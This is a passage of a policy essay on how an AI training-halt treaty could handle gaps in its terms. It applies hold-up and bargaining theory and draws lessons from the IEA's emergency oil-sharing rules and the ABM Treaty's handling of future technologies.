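Each state could hold the right to fill gaps for its own territory. Governments would accept this most readily, since it takes nothing from them. But if the halt needs all three states, A still has to win over each of the others, and its calculation is unchanged: 15 if it invests and 20 if it does not.

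Requiring unanimity also leaves A with 15 or 20. It makes the treaty easier to sign, because no state ever has to accept a cap it has rejected, but it gives every signatory a veto, including those whose cooperation isn't necessary for the halt.

Under a weighted majority, the threshold determines which states have a veto. Suppose A has 40% of the votes, B 35% and C 25%. With a threshold of 80%, all three must agree to pass a cap, so each has a veto. With 70%, A and B must both agree, so each has a veto and C has none. With 60%, any two states can pass a cap, so no state has a veto.

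We can calculate A's share in that last case with the Shapley value, the method Hart and Moore use. It gives each party its average contribution across every order in which the parties could join a group. Assume that A's verification is useful only to a group that includes A. If A joins first, it adds nothing, because one state cannot pass a cap. If it joins second, it adds 120. If it joins third, it adds only 60, because B and C could already run a halt worth 60 without it. The average is 60, so A nets 35 after its spending, compared with 20 if it had not invested. A majority rule thus encourages A to invest even though the others can outvote it.

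Hart and Moore recommend simple majority voting when a project needs more than half of a group but could spare any one member. That might describe a group of middle-sized AI powers, but it would not describe two states that together control most of the world's AI chips.

A standing body of officials or engineers could also set the cap. Hart and Moore generally advise against giving control to outsiders, because an outsider takes a share of the gains and leaves less for those who invest. If the three states had to buy the body's consent, A would receive a quarter of 120 and net 5, against 15 if it did not invest. Staff on fixed salaries who cannot sell their decisions would avoid this problem, but their independence alone would not make A invest. If the body gave each state a third of the value, A would again net 15 by investing, against 20 if it did not. The body would also need the power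 to make the three states share A's costs, so that A would net about 32 by investing.

Outsiders can still help when two parties both need an incentive to invest. In one of Hart and Moore's cases, if one party owns the asset, it keeps the full return on its investment and the other keeps half. If an outsider has the third vote and the majority decides, both keep two thirds. Deciding ownership by a later coin toss would be even better, since each would keep three quarters, but governments seem unlikely to settle a compute cap that way.

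The last option is to transfer the right to fill gaps to a different holder when the halt is activated. Hart explains the idea through work by Aghion and Patrick Bolton on start-ups. A founder values her job and her vision for the company, while an investor wants his money back. If the founder always has control, she may keep a failing company alive at the investor's expense. If the investor always has control, he may destroy things that matter to her, and she is too poor to pay him to stop. Under certain assumptions, the best contract gives the founder control in good times and the investor control in bad times.

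Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found this pattern in venture capital contracts for technology companies. An investor might gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a preset level, and give up most of his rights if the company did very well. Control passes when a measured event occurs, even if nobody has breached the contract.

A halt treaty could require unanimity in normal times, when governments care most about sovereignty and delay does little harm, and a 60% majority after activation, when delay is dangerous. If A expected the majority to settle the cap, it would invest beforehand. The trigger is the weak point, because experts may disagree about whether an AI incident is serious enough to activate the treaty, whereas accountants can measure a company's net worth. And if activation requires unanimity, a pivotal state can make its demands at that vote.

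| Who sets the cap | A's net gain if it invests | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself, all three necessary | 15 | 20 |
| All three by unanimity | 15 | 20 |
| Weighted majority with a 60% threshold | 35 | 20 |
| Standing body that divides the value and A's costs equally | 32 | 20 |
| Unanimity before activation, 60% majority afterwards | 35 | 20 |

The last three results assume that an outvoted state obeys. If the halt fails without C's chips or factories, C can ignore the vote and demand what it wants in return for cooperating, and A is once again better off not investing. Voting rules can take power away from a state that has only a vote, but they can do much less about one that has real authority over something the halt requires.

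### How the default outcome sets the price

When two sides bargain with equal skill, each can expect what it would have without a deal plus half of what the deal adds. Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*, give the standard formula, in which a side's payoff is

d + ½ × (R − D)

where d is what that side gets if the talks fail, D is the total that both sides get if they fail, and R is the total if they agree.

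Suppose an agreed cap is worth 100 in total to two states, one that leads in AI and one that is behind. If the treaty allows unlimited training until they agree, continued disagreement might be worth 30 to the leader and −10 to the other state. Agreement then adds 80, and if they split that gain equally, the leader ends up with 70 and the other state with 30. If a strict provisional cap applies until they agree, disagreement might be worth −10 to the leader and 10 to the other state. Agreement then adds 100, and an equal split leaves the leader with 40 and the other state with 60. Both states must consent in either case, but changing the default moves 30 from the leader to the other state, even though they reach agreement and the default never applies for long.

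For the same reason, a veto over filling a blank cap helps a state that wants to keep training much more than a veto over changing an existing cap. In *Climate Contracts*, Harstad (2012) found that countries invest too little when an agreement is short or close to expiry, but that an incomplete agreement can achieve the best possible result if the parties can renegotiate it. His Belfer Center policy brief, *Designing Climate Treaties*, recommends commitments that stay in force until every signatory agrees to change them, and notes that trade agreements already work much like this.

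That advice works best when the existing commitment is roughly right or errs on the strict side. If better algorithms made the cap too loose, the state that gained most from the loose cap could block a correction.

Che and Sákovics find that making failure worse for everyone can encourage investment. Most models of hold-up assume that the parties finish investing before they negotiate. In theirs, a party that has not invested can still do so while the talks continue. Its partner expects it to invest later and therefore offers worse terms today, so the party gains by investing now. If the talks are likely to continue, the main danger is that a party would rather have no deal, and making failure worse reduces that danger. Joint ownership, which lets each side block the other, can then be the best arrangement. When the talks may break down at any moment, the older advice still holds.

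A standby treaty would pass through both situations. In the years before activation, states could build up verification while they talked, and a shared veto might do little harm. In a crisis, they would have no time to catch up. This is another reason to change the rule when the treaty is activated. It also favours a strict provisional cap as the default. Unlimited training would be a painful default too, but it would cause the danger that the treaty exists to prevent.

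A strict default strengthens the other states' position only if the leader would respect it. If the leader ignored the provisional cap and kept training, the states would in effect be bargaining under unlimited training, and the leader would also have broken the treaty.

### Would a shared danger force a quick settlement?

Fearon's model suggests that the danger of a common catastrophe shortens bargaining between governments, but not necessarily by enough.

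He treats cooperation as two problems in sequence. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then they have to enforce it. The bargaining is a war of attrition. Two states would both prefer either of two deals to none, but each wants a different one, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

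where x and y are the first state's share under the deal it prefers and under the other deal, r is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what a year without a deal costs each of them. The benefits of the deal are worth 1 a year in total. With a discount rate of 5%, the formula gives these illustrative delays:

| Difference between the deals (x − y) | Yearly cost to each state of having no deal | Expected delay |
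|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 years |
| 0.2 | 2 | 10 months |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 weeks |
| 0.6 | 10 | 7 months |

In the third row, each state loses ten times the deal's total yearly benefit for every year of delay, yet the delay still averages ten weeks. In that time, ten thousand chips of the kind described earlier could complete two runs of 1.2 × 10^25 operations each.

The objection is strongest when governments think they may have no future to bargain over. If they discounted the future at 50% a year, the ten weeks would shrink to one. But governments have good reason to hold out if they expect to live for decades with the ranking that a halt would freeze. Fearon stresses that a long horizon makes a deal easier to enforce but harder to reach. He suggests that this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than earlier theories of cooperation did.

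As the last row of the table shows, states hold out longer when the range of possible outcomes is wider. Drafters can therefore shorten a future dispute by narrowing the range, even without settling the issue. A treaty that limited the cap to between 10^24 and 10^25 operations would leave less to fight over than one that left the cap blank.

The model simplifies by allowing only two deals and assuming that each state knows how much delay harms the other. Real negotiators could look for a compromise, though Fearon notes that leaders often find it hard to make new offers because they must first win over ministries and interest groups at home. They can also bluff about what they would accept, which would probably lengthen the talks. The formula also can't be used to predict which state will win. Fearon calls the state with less to lose from failure the more powerful one, but in his equilibrium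 the chance that a state gives in depends on how much delay harms the other state, not on how much it harms the state itself.

Governments may also disagree about the danger itself, and one that considers the risk of catastrophe small will see little harm in delay. A quick settlement is not always a good sign. Fearon observes that if states expect that nobody can enforce a deal, they may as well concede at once, since they do not intend to keep it.

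### Can the fear of hold-up bring more states in?

The other challenge comes from treaty models in which hold-up is useful. These models start from countries' temptation to stay out of a treaty. Suppose there are ten countries, each unit of pollution that anyone cuts is worth 1 to every country, and the cost to a country is half the square of the units it cuts. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. In a coalition of three, each member cuts 3, because it also counts the benefit to the other two. Each member gains 16 from the total cuts and bears a cost of 4.5, so it nets 11.5. It would net the same if it left. In a coalition of four, a member nets 14, but it would net 15.5 if it left. The coalition therefore cannot grow beyond three, a result that Harstad describes as typical of models with this kind of cost.

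Battaglini and Harstad (2012), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found a way past this limit. In their model, countries can write pollution limits into a treaty but not investments in clean technology. Near the end of a treaty, members invest too little because they fear the next round of bargaining. A long treaty mostly avoids the problem, but only a large coalition wants one. A small coalition prefers a short treaty, in the hope that more countries will join next time. If a country leaves a large coalition, it can therefore expect the rest to switch to a short treaty and invest less, and the resulting pollution will harm everyone, including the country that left. Many countries may stay to avoid this. Under some conditions the incomplete treaty leads to the best possible outcome, while one that also covered investments would attract few members.

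The Belfer Center brief adds that the treaty must require the parties to set its length after they know who has joined. If the length is already fixed, leaving does not shorten it.

Eichner and Kollenbach, in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, showed that the result is sensitive to how quickly investments take effect. They added a second clean technology that starts working within the same treaty period. Members don't underinvest in it, because it brings benefits before the next negotiation. They cite solar and onshore wind projects, which take less than two years, compared with an average of five to ten years for a large dam. If the fast technology is cheap enough, countries rely on it, a short treaty does little harm, and leaving carries no penalty.

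Under their condition for members to stay, up to 21 countries can form a stable coalition when there is no fast technology. The limit falls to four if a fast technology costs the same as the slow one, and to three if it costs a fifth as much. These figures assume that countries value the next period at 90% of the present one and that the slow technology has a relative cost of 1 in the model's units.

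For a halt treaty, the comparable question is how quickly states could build verification. New chips with built-in meters would take years to replace the existing stock, so fear of a short treaty might keep states in. Software that records chip activity could perhaps be ready within months. If it worked well, it would make the treaty easier to verify, but the threat of a short treaty would do less to keep states in.

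These models also leave out the state that matters most in a crisis, the pivotal state whose departure would end the halt. Eichner and Kollenbach assume that the coalition chooses whatever is best for its members as a whole, so no member uses its position to extract a better deal. In their model, when one country leaves, the others continue with a smaller and shorter agreement. If a pivotal state left, it would lose the halt along with everyone else, which gives it a reason to stay if it values the halt at all. But because the others need it, it could still get concessions from them in return for staying, even if it meant to stay all along.

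## Emergency oil sharing since 1974: terms and default fixed in advance

In 1974, sixteen governments of oil-consuming countries concluded a standby treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, which created the International Energy Agency (IEA) and a system for sharing oil in an emergency. Sharing begins only when the system is activated, but the treaty sets out in advance, mostly in numbers, what each member must then do. According to the IEA's official history, the design goes back to the oil crisis of 1973–74. At that time, industrial countries could respond together only by a unanimous decision of the OECD, their joint economic organisation, and opposition within it would have made any effective response impossible.

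### What the members promised

Each member must always hold enough oil to last 90 days without net imports (originally 60) and keep a plan ready for cutting consumption. The other duties depend on how much oil the members lose, measured against normal consumption over four recent quarters.

| Event | What members must do |
|---|---|
| The group loses at least 7% | Each cuts consumption by 7%, and they share the available oil |
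| The group loses at least 12% | Each cuts consumption by 10%, and they share the available oil |
| Members have drawn half of the required reserves | They share the available oil and vote on further measures, including deeper cuts |
| One member loses more than 7% | That member absorbs the first 7%, and the others make up the rest in proportion to their consumption |

Only the third row leaves the size of the cuts open, and even there the treaty names who decides.

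When the whole group is short of oil, each member has a "supply right" equal to the consumption the treaty still permits, minus the amount the member should draw from its reserves. Reserves cover the shortfall that remains after the cuts in consumption, and each member covers a share proportional to the reserves it must hold.

Suppose countries A and B each consume 10 million barrels of oil a day. A produces half of its oil and B imports all of it. An embargo then cuts B's supply by 2 million barrels a day, or 10% of their combined consumption. If both must reduce consumption by 7%, they may consume 9.3 million each, or 18.6 million together, but only 18 million is available. Reserves must supply the other 0.6 million. B normally imports twice as much as A and must hold twice the reserves, so B draws 0.4 million and A draws 0.2 million. Each country's supply right is its permitted consumption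 minus its reserve draw, which is 9.1 million for A and 8.9 million for B. Since A has 10 million and B has 8 million, A must send B 0.9 million barrels a day.

The formula counts the reserves that a country must hold, whether or not it holds them. If B had no reserves, its supply right would still be 8.9 million, and it would have to consume 0.4 million less than A. The treaty contains no other clear penalty for failing to hold reserves. A country with more reserves than it must hold may use the surplus instead of cutting consumption. Members therefore gain by preparing, whereas in the climate talks that Harstad describes, countries that prepare face heavier demands.

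The treaty has much less detail on price. It requires fair treatment and a price in line with "comparable commercial transactions". The members' first detailed rules barred abnormal profits and gave long-term contract prices preference over spot prices. Oil companies pushed for market prices, and by 1994 the rules left the price to the buyer and seller. Hart and Moore would have advised fixing the price and leaving more freedom elsewhere. In *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981), the US Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, doubted that the system would work, partly because there was no way to settle price disputes between members. It also cited data errors and misleading reserve figures. The US Departments of Energy and Justice replied that a test in 1980 had shown that the system worked.

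### Activation unless voted down

The IEA's secretariat, its permanent staff, must start the process by making a finding when a loss above one of the thresholds has occurred or "can reasonably be expected to occur". A committee of officials from the member countries then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, must meet within the next 48 hours and has 48 more to stop the measures. Unless the Board stops them, members must carry them out within 15 days. According to the IEA's history, the process takes 24 days at most and should move faster in a real emergency.

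If the Board cannot agree, the measures go ahead. By contrast, the euro area's rescue fund needs a vote in favour even in an emergency, although an 85% majority is then enough.

Each country has three basic votes, plus extra votes based on its oil consumption. In the voting table of February 2022, the United States has 45 of the 190 votes, Japan 17 and Germany 10, while 20 of the 30 countries have only three or four. From the table, we can work out who can block each kind of decision.

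| Decision | What it takes | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop group-wide sharing after a finding | 114 votes and 23 countries | Any 8 countries, or 4 with at least 77 votes, such as the United States, Japan, Germany and Spain |
| Stop sharing for a single country after a finding | 27 countries | Any 4 countries |
| Start sharing without a finding | 114 votes and half of the basic votes cast | Countries with at least 77 votes, such as the same four |
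| Create a duty that the treaty does not contain | Every country that votes | Any one country |

The United States cannot stop group-wide sharing alone, and it needs at least three allies to prevent the other countries from stopping it. The 20 European Union countries in the table could prevent the others from stopping it, but they would need three more countries to stop it themselves. Abstentions help the measures go ahead, because stopping them requires a share of all the votes, not just of those cast. IEA (2026) lists 32 members, two more than the table, which leaves out Latvia and Norway.

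A group of countries' power over sharing depends heavily on whether the secretariat has made a finding. For example, the United States, Japan, Germany and Spain can together prevent group-wide sharing from starting if there is no finding, but once there is one, they can keep it going even if every other member opposes it.

The treaty also has a default for ending the measures. They lapse once the secretariat finds that the loss has fallen below the threshold, unless a special majority votes to keep them.

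### The crises of 1979–81 and 1990–91

Iranian oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978, during the revolution. By March 1979, the secretariat judged the loss too small for group-wide sharing, although some members had individually lost more than 7%. The Board agreed instead that members would reduce their demand by 2 million barrels a day, about 5% of their consumption. The British energy secretary, Tony Benn, called this "firm, prompt and co-ordinated action" in Parliament (Hansard 1979). The IEA's history criticises the decision because it was not legally binding and gave no country a target of its own, which made it hard to hold anyone responsible. According to GAO, the crisis raised world oil prices by 160% without a shortage of 7% or more.

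In May 1979 Sweden, whose shortfall exceeded 7%, formally asked the other members to share oil with it. The size of the shortfall gave it a strong claim, but the secretariat had made no finding, so action required a Board vote, and too few members were in favour. The Board sent the case back to the secretariat, which attributed the shortage to a severe winter, reduced Soviet deliveries, price controls and technical problems. The IEA's executive director, Ulf Lantzke, found several oil companies willing to help, and the shortage eased. The IEA's history, which runs to 1994, records no other formal request.

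A year later, Lantzke wrote to the member governments that the system covered shortages caused by war, natural disaster or deliberate export cuts. It did not cover shortages caused by strikes or ordinary market movements, or any that would soon end. The treaty contains none of these exclusions, but the Board had asked for the letter and adopted it as the secretariat's guide. The treaty had set a numerical threshold but left open which causes of a shortage would count, and its members settled this only after a country had tried to use the system.

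When Iraq and Iran went to war in the autumn of 1980, the market lost about 4 million barrels a day. The members agreed to draw on stocks, discourage purchases at high prices and help countries that ran short. One stated purpose was to keep any member from reaching the point where it could claim oil under the treaty. GAO described this as an informal sharing system that might replace the formal rules for single countries. The US Departments of State and Energy disputed that description.

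Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 removed as much as 4.3 million barrels a day from the market, according to a 2005 IEA factsheet. The loss stayed below the 7% threshold for the group and for every member, and for months the IEA did not call for a release of reserves either. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990) called the threshold arbitrary and predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk if the others asked them to share. The journal's *What IEA Has Told the Oil Market* later complained that the agency had seen no physical shortage that autumn, even though fear for supplies was reducing demand by 1.2 million barrels a day.

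On 17 January 1991, when the US-led attack on Iraqi forces began, the IEA activated a plan to supply 2.5 million barrels a day. The members had learned from 1979, so the plan was binding and set out each country's contribution, including how much should come from stocks and how much from lower demand.

### Stock releases in place of sharing

Since then, members have usually responded by releasing stocks into the market and letting buyers compete for them. They did so in 2005 after Hurricane Katrina, in 2011 during the Libyan crisis and twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to the IEA web page *Oil security and emergency response*, members "may decide" to release stocks, whereas under the treaty they "shall" share oil once the conditions are met.

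The members have almost certainly never used the formal sharing system. According to the IEA's history, they had not used it by 1994. For later years, Hellenic Shipping News' *IEA Member Countries agree to new emergency oil stock release* (2022) and AzerNEWS's *IEA nations agree to release 400 million barrels of oil* (2026) list the agency's collective actions, all of which were stock releases.

The largest release began in March 2026. The war with Iran, which started on 28 February, had cut oil traffic through the Strait of Hormuz to less than 10% of its normal level. On 11 March, IEA members agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels. ARY News' *IEA to launch largest-ever release of oil reserves* (2026) gives their consumption as 45 million barrels a day, so the release equalled about nine days of use.

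A rough calculation suggests that this crisis passed the threshold. The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas, so a 90% fall in traffic would remove about 18% of world oil supply. Under its 1994 manual, the secretariat assumes that members lose oil in proportion to the world when it lacks detailed figures. On that assumption, other routes and producers would have had to replace 11 of those 18 percentage points to keep the members' loss down to 7%. Yet reports of the March decision mention neither a finding by the secretariat nor any plan to share oil.

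The members decided only 11 days after the war began but left the pace of the release to each government. Asian and Pacific members could supply oil at once, while members in the Americas and Europe would start at the end of March, according to Newsmax's *IEA* (2026). By 7 October about 100 million barrels had still not reached the market, as Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026) reported, and diesel prices had hit records in many countries.

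President Trump warned before the G7 leaders' video conference on 2 October that he might ban US diesel exports unless the other members put more fuel on the market. The G7 agreed that day to release 100 million barrels over four months. The governments also said that they would not restrict energy exports to one another, according to UA.News' *IEA accelerates oil reserve release amid tight diesel market* (2026). The wider IEA membership backed a faster release five days later. Schuler (2026), in *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On*, put that release at about 100 million barrels, including more than 20 million of diesel. JPMorgan analysts thought that the G7 announcement mostly sped up deliveries that governments had already promised.

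The pace of the release was an open term, and the United States used the other countries' need for its diesel to press for a settlement. This looks like hold-up, except that Trump was partly demanding that the others deliver oil they had already pledged. The treaty's formula would have determined each country's share, although a government could still have refused to supply it.

### Did the fixed threshold fail?

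The case that it failed is that the treaty's triggers measure lost supply, while governments cared about price. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* explains that a country that loses one supplier bids for oil from others, which raises the price and reduces consumption everywhere. A very costly disruption may therefore never appear as a 7% loss in any one country. Amending the treaty requires unanimity, and the 7% threshold was still in the 2022 text. By then, the members had created a looser procedure alongside the treaty.

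A badly chosen threshold only partly explains why governments avoided the system. Sweden passed the threshold in 1979 and still did not get a finding. If the rough calculation for 2026 is right, the whole group passed it by a wide margin. Governments probably also disliked giving up control of their own oil, and a stock release required less of them.

On a more favourable reading, informal bargaining worked better because the members had a formal system to fall back on. The best evidence is from late 1980, when the members helped countries in difficulty partly to avoid formal claims. Sweden also received help after its request, though not the oil sharing it had asked for. But a default affects bargaining only if the parties expect it to apply, and Sweden's experience gave them reason to doubt that it would. The treaty's permanent duties were probably more useful than its trigger. Without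 large reserves and a system for collecting data from oil companies, the members would have had much less oil to release and less idea of how much they needed.

If the threshold was the problem, negotiators should be wary of tying an AI halt to a single number. If a halt began only when a developer exceeded 10^26 operations in one training run, a company with better algorithms could build a dangerous model well below that figure, just as oil prices soared without a 7% shortage. A treaty could add other triggers, such as a failed safety test or a serious incident, and let a majority revise the number. Negotiators should also specify which causes justify a halt. Otherwise someone will have to decide, after the first alarm, whether a model's escape through carelessness qualifies.

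On the favourable reading, a numerical threshold can be useful even if it never triggers anything, because governments may accept voluntary limits to stay below it. They must believe that a halt would otherwise follow, which depends on who makes the finding. If the IEA's secretariat does not respond to a member's request within 72 hours, the member can go to the Board, but needs a majority there for action. A halt treaty could instead treat silence as a finding, so that a majority would be needed to prevent the halt. This would make a halt on weak evidence more likely, so the parties would need a quick way to lift it.

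AI negotiators also could not count on an equivalent of the stock release. Every extra barrel of oil helps a little, even if some members deliver late, but if nine developers stop training and a tenth continues, most of the danger may remain, and the tenth gains ground on the others. The oil shocks came from outside the group, so the members shared an interest in responding, whereas some of the governments voting on an AI halt would host the laboratories it would stop.

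## The ABM Treaty: future technologies left to mutual agreement

The oil-sharing treaty had a secretariat to make findings and a board that could outvote any single member. A treaty between two rivals usually has neither. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. They left limits on any future kind of system for both to agree on later.

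Each side worried about the other's missile defences because a country with good defences might hope to survive retaliation for its own attack. Its rival would then build more missiles to get through. The 1972 ABM Treaty therefore banned nationwide defences. It let each side defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers in each. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one.

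### What the drafters could count

Most of the limits were numerical and applied to hardware that existed in 1972, when an ABM system consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars. Each party could count the other's launchers by satellite. For radars, the parties multiplied average power in watts by antenna area in square metres, and barred most modern radars with a product above three million outside the permitted sites. A radar that emitted 30 kilowatts through a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit.

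A laser that destroyed missiles would have no interceptor or launcher, so these measures would not apply to it. The drafters could foresee such a weapon but had no basis for choosing a limit. They addressed the problem in Agreed Statement D, one of seven that the heads of the two delegations initialled with the treaty. According to *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the statement covered future ABM systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. The parties would have to discuss specific limits on these systems in a joint commission and agree to them by amendment.

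The Standing Consultative Commission had an American half and a Soviet half. Under its 1973 regulations, the two commissioners took turns as chair and met in private. The regulations contain no voting rule and no tie-breaker. An amendment also needed ratification in both countries, which for the United States meant a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Mutual agreement worked for small matters. FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* lists procedures agreed in 1974 for dismantling old equipment and a June 1985 understanding on air-defence radars at test ranges. In another agreed statement, the Standing Consultative Commission narrowed the phrase "tested in an ABM mode" and promised to resolve later doubts about radars "on a mutually acceptable basis".

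Statement D came with a strict default against deployment. The Department of State (1972) told President Nixon that neither side could deploy a new kind of system without an amendment, because the treaty permitted only interceptors, launchers and radars. A government that wanted to deploy lasers would therefore need its rival's agreement.

The treaty was less clear about development and testing. Article V banned both for ABM systems based at sea, in the air or in space, and for mobile systems on land. Whether it also banned testing a laser in orbit depended on whether a laser counted as an "ABM system".

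Ignorance about the technology only partly explains this gap. In October 1985 Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, reviewed the negotiating record and summarised it in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*. According to his summary, the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, but the Soviet Union had resisted and only reluctantly accepted the limit on deployment.

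### The reinterpretation of 1985

President Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, including weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty authorised the development and testing of systems based on new physical concepts and restricted only their deployment. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McFarlane (1985) told Reagan that officials had arrived at this reading while searching the treaty and the record for the boundaries of SDI research.

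Supporters of the older, narrow reading relied on the treaty's definition of an ABM system, which describes the system by its function, countering strategic missiles in flight, and adds that it "currently" consists of the three familiar components. On this reading, an orbiting laser is an ABM system, and Article V forbids testing it. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) defended the broad reading, arguing that Statement D would add nothing to the limits on deployment if the definition already covered future systems. It also argued that the drafters of Article V were probably thinking only of missiles, because the article bans launchers that reload rapidly but does not mention lasers, which can fire continuously.

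The argument about Statement D is weaker than it looks, because negotiators often repeat a rule for emphasis. The statement opens with its purpose, which is to ensure that the parties keep their promise not to deploy. Nitze thought the legal position was ambiguous. Both governments accepted that to "create" a system could include developing and testing it.

By this time the United States denied that the treaty contained the restrictions its own negotiators had asked for, while the Soviet Union insisted on them, although its negotiators had resisted them.

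The United States and the Soviet Union had also swapped methods of interpretation in a dispute about a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet Union relied only on the treaty's sentence exempting radars that track objects in space. The United States appealed to the purpose of the whole treaty and called the radar a violation. Nitze warned McFarlane that a literal reading of Statement D would weaken the American case against the radar.

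On 11 October Reagan decided to keep SDI within the narrow interpretation of the treaty as long as the programme received the support it needed, although he thought a broader interpretation was "fully justified" (White House, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*, 1985). The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reports that many European members of NATO had opposed the broader interpretation. Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, had complained that it would gut the whole agreement. In response to the allies, Secretary of State George Shultz announced later that month that the United States would keep observing the narrow interpretation.

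### Why the United States held back

If both rivals must agree on how to fill a gap and no outsider can decide, the side that is ready to act on its own reading tends to gain the practical right to fill it. The other side can refuse to agree but can't stop it from acting. The United States seemed to be in this position in 1985, yet it didn't use the right.

Sixteen months later, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to go beyond the narrow reading of the treaty. He complained that Delta 181, an SDI experiment that had been meant to hit a target in space, was now "redesigned to miss". According to *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), in Foreign Relations of the United States, Reagan asked, "Why should we go to Congress, just do it?" Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, answered that Congress could cut the programme's funding if they surprised it. Shultz pointed out that existing appropriations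 limited SDI to the narrow reading.

The Senate also had a claim to know what it had approved. When it considered the treaty in 1972, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird had said that he understood it in the narrow sense. Senator Sam Nunn, who was now reading the negotiating record himself, predicted a "constitutional crisis" if the president treated the Senate's understanding as irrelevant (Chayes, 1987, *Constitutional drama. Washington's wrangle over the meaning of the ABM Treaty*). News of the meeting leaked, and a week later White House staff wrote that the leak had made it "virtually impossible" for Reagan simply to restructure the programme (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*).

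There are other explanations for the restraint. Weinberger admitted that he had nothing ready to deploy, and Nitze calculated in 1985 that the narrow reading left enough room for the planned five-year programme of $26 billion. The military chiefs agreed that the United States would be worse off if the Soviet Union left the treaty. The United States therefore gave up fairly little at first by holding back. But the change to Delta 181 was a real sacrifice, and the officials who feared for their budget said so in private, where they had little reason to exaggerate the power of Congress. The Senate and the allies probably did delay the tests, though nobody can say by how much.

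None of this pressure came through the joint commission. Washington was not asking for an amendment, so Moscow had nothing to veto.

The State Department proposed that the two governments fill the gap by setting thresholds for new devices, based on power and optics size for lasers and on velocity for interceptors. Each side could test freely below the thresholds, and they would agree on limits for tests above them. Weinberger did not want to haggle with the Soviets "over how many watts" a laser might have. He argued that negotiating would eventually require the United States to prohibit something, and he did not know what that could be.

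Illustrative figures show when such an offer appeals to the side with the new technology. Suppose free testing is worth 30 to that side. If backlash from legislators, allies and the rival would reduce that value by 10, acting alone is worth 20, and the side will reject any agreed limit worth less. If the backlash would reduce it by 40, acting alone would be worse than keeping to the narrow reading, so even an agreed limit worth 5 is attractive. The State Department reasoned this way, hoping that agreed thresholds would win support for SDI in Congress.

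The parties had to review the treaty every five years, but the reviews did not close the gap. The FAS list shows that those of 1977 and 1982 ended in joint communiqués. Before the third, in 1988, *National Security Decision Directive 312*, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, instructed the American delegation to record its position on outstanding disputes but not to negotiate over them. That review ended with separate statements, issued a day apart.

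### Drawing a line in the 1990s

The treaty allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, known as theatre defences, but forbade either side to give them the ability to stop strategic missiles or to test them in that role. It also left open how fast or how far a missile had to fly to count as strategic.

The United States and Russia agreed on a framework for this question in November 1995. At Helsinki in March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin settled the main figures, which the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997) reproduces. In tests of theatre defences, target missiles could fly no faster than 5 km a second and no farther than 3,500 km. A missile with a range of 10,000 km needs a speed of roughly 7 km a second, so the speed limit was well below that of an intercontinental missile. Both limits applied to the target's flight, which the other side could track, and not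 to what an interceptor might secretly be able to do.

The presidents also closed part of the gap that Statement D had left by agreeing not to develop, test or deploy space-based theatre interceptors, or substitutes for them based on other physical principles. Twelve years earlier, McFarlane had claimed that the treaty authorised development and testing involving new physical concepts.

Mutual consent could thus produce precise numbers when both governments wanted the treaty to last, but it was slow. Negotiators signed the final documents in New York in September 1997, almost two years after the framework. The Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* explains that by then Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the United States and Russia in the commission. The United States never ratified the package, and it did not take effect.

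### The withdrawal of 2001

In 2000 the United States sought an amendment to permit a limited national missile defence, but did not reach agreement with Russia. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal. The withdrawal took effect six months later, on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, and work began on a missile defence test site in Alaska soon afterwards. The treaty allowed a party to leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the party itself decided whether they had.

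Statement D played little part in the treaty's end. The treaty had explicitly banned a national missile defence from the start, and it ended over that ban, so a better clause on future technologies would not have saved it.

However, the right to withdraw limited the value of a veto over any open term. A government that can leave on six months' notice will not concede more for its rival's consent than it would lose through six months of waiting and the diplomatic damage. This helps explain why Mikhail Gorbachev, as *National Security Decision Directive 250* in Foreign Relations of the United States records, pressed Reagan at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 to promise not to use that right.

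Leaving the treaty had drawbacks, though. In 1972 the American delegation declared that the United States would have a basis for withdrawing if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years. They did not reach such an agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another 24 years.

### A new training method under a US-China halt

Suppose a treaty between the United States and China caps the compute of any single training run. A laboratory in one country then trains thousands of small models, each below the cap, and merges them into one that is as capable as a banned model. Its government says this is allowed because the treaty does not mention merging, while the other government says that merging defeats the treaty's purpose. If each country had a veto in the US-China executive council that some drafters propose, the council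 could record the disagreement but not resolve it, and the laboratory could continue merging models in the meantime.

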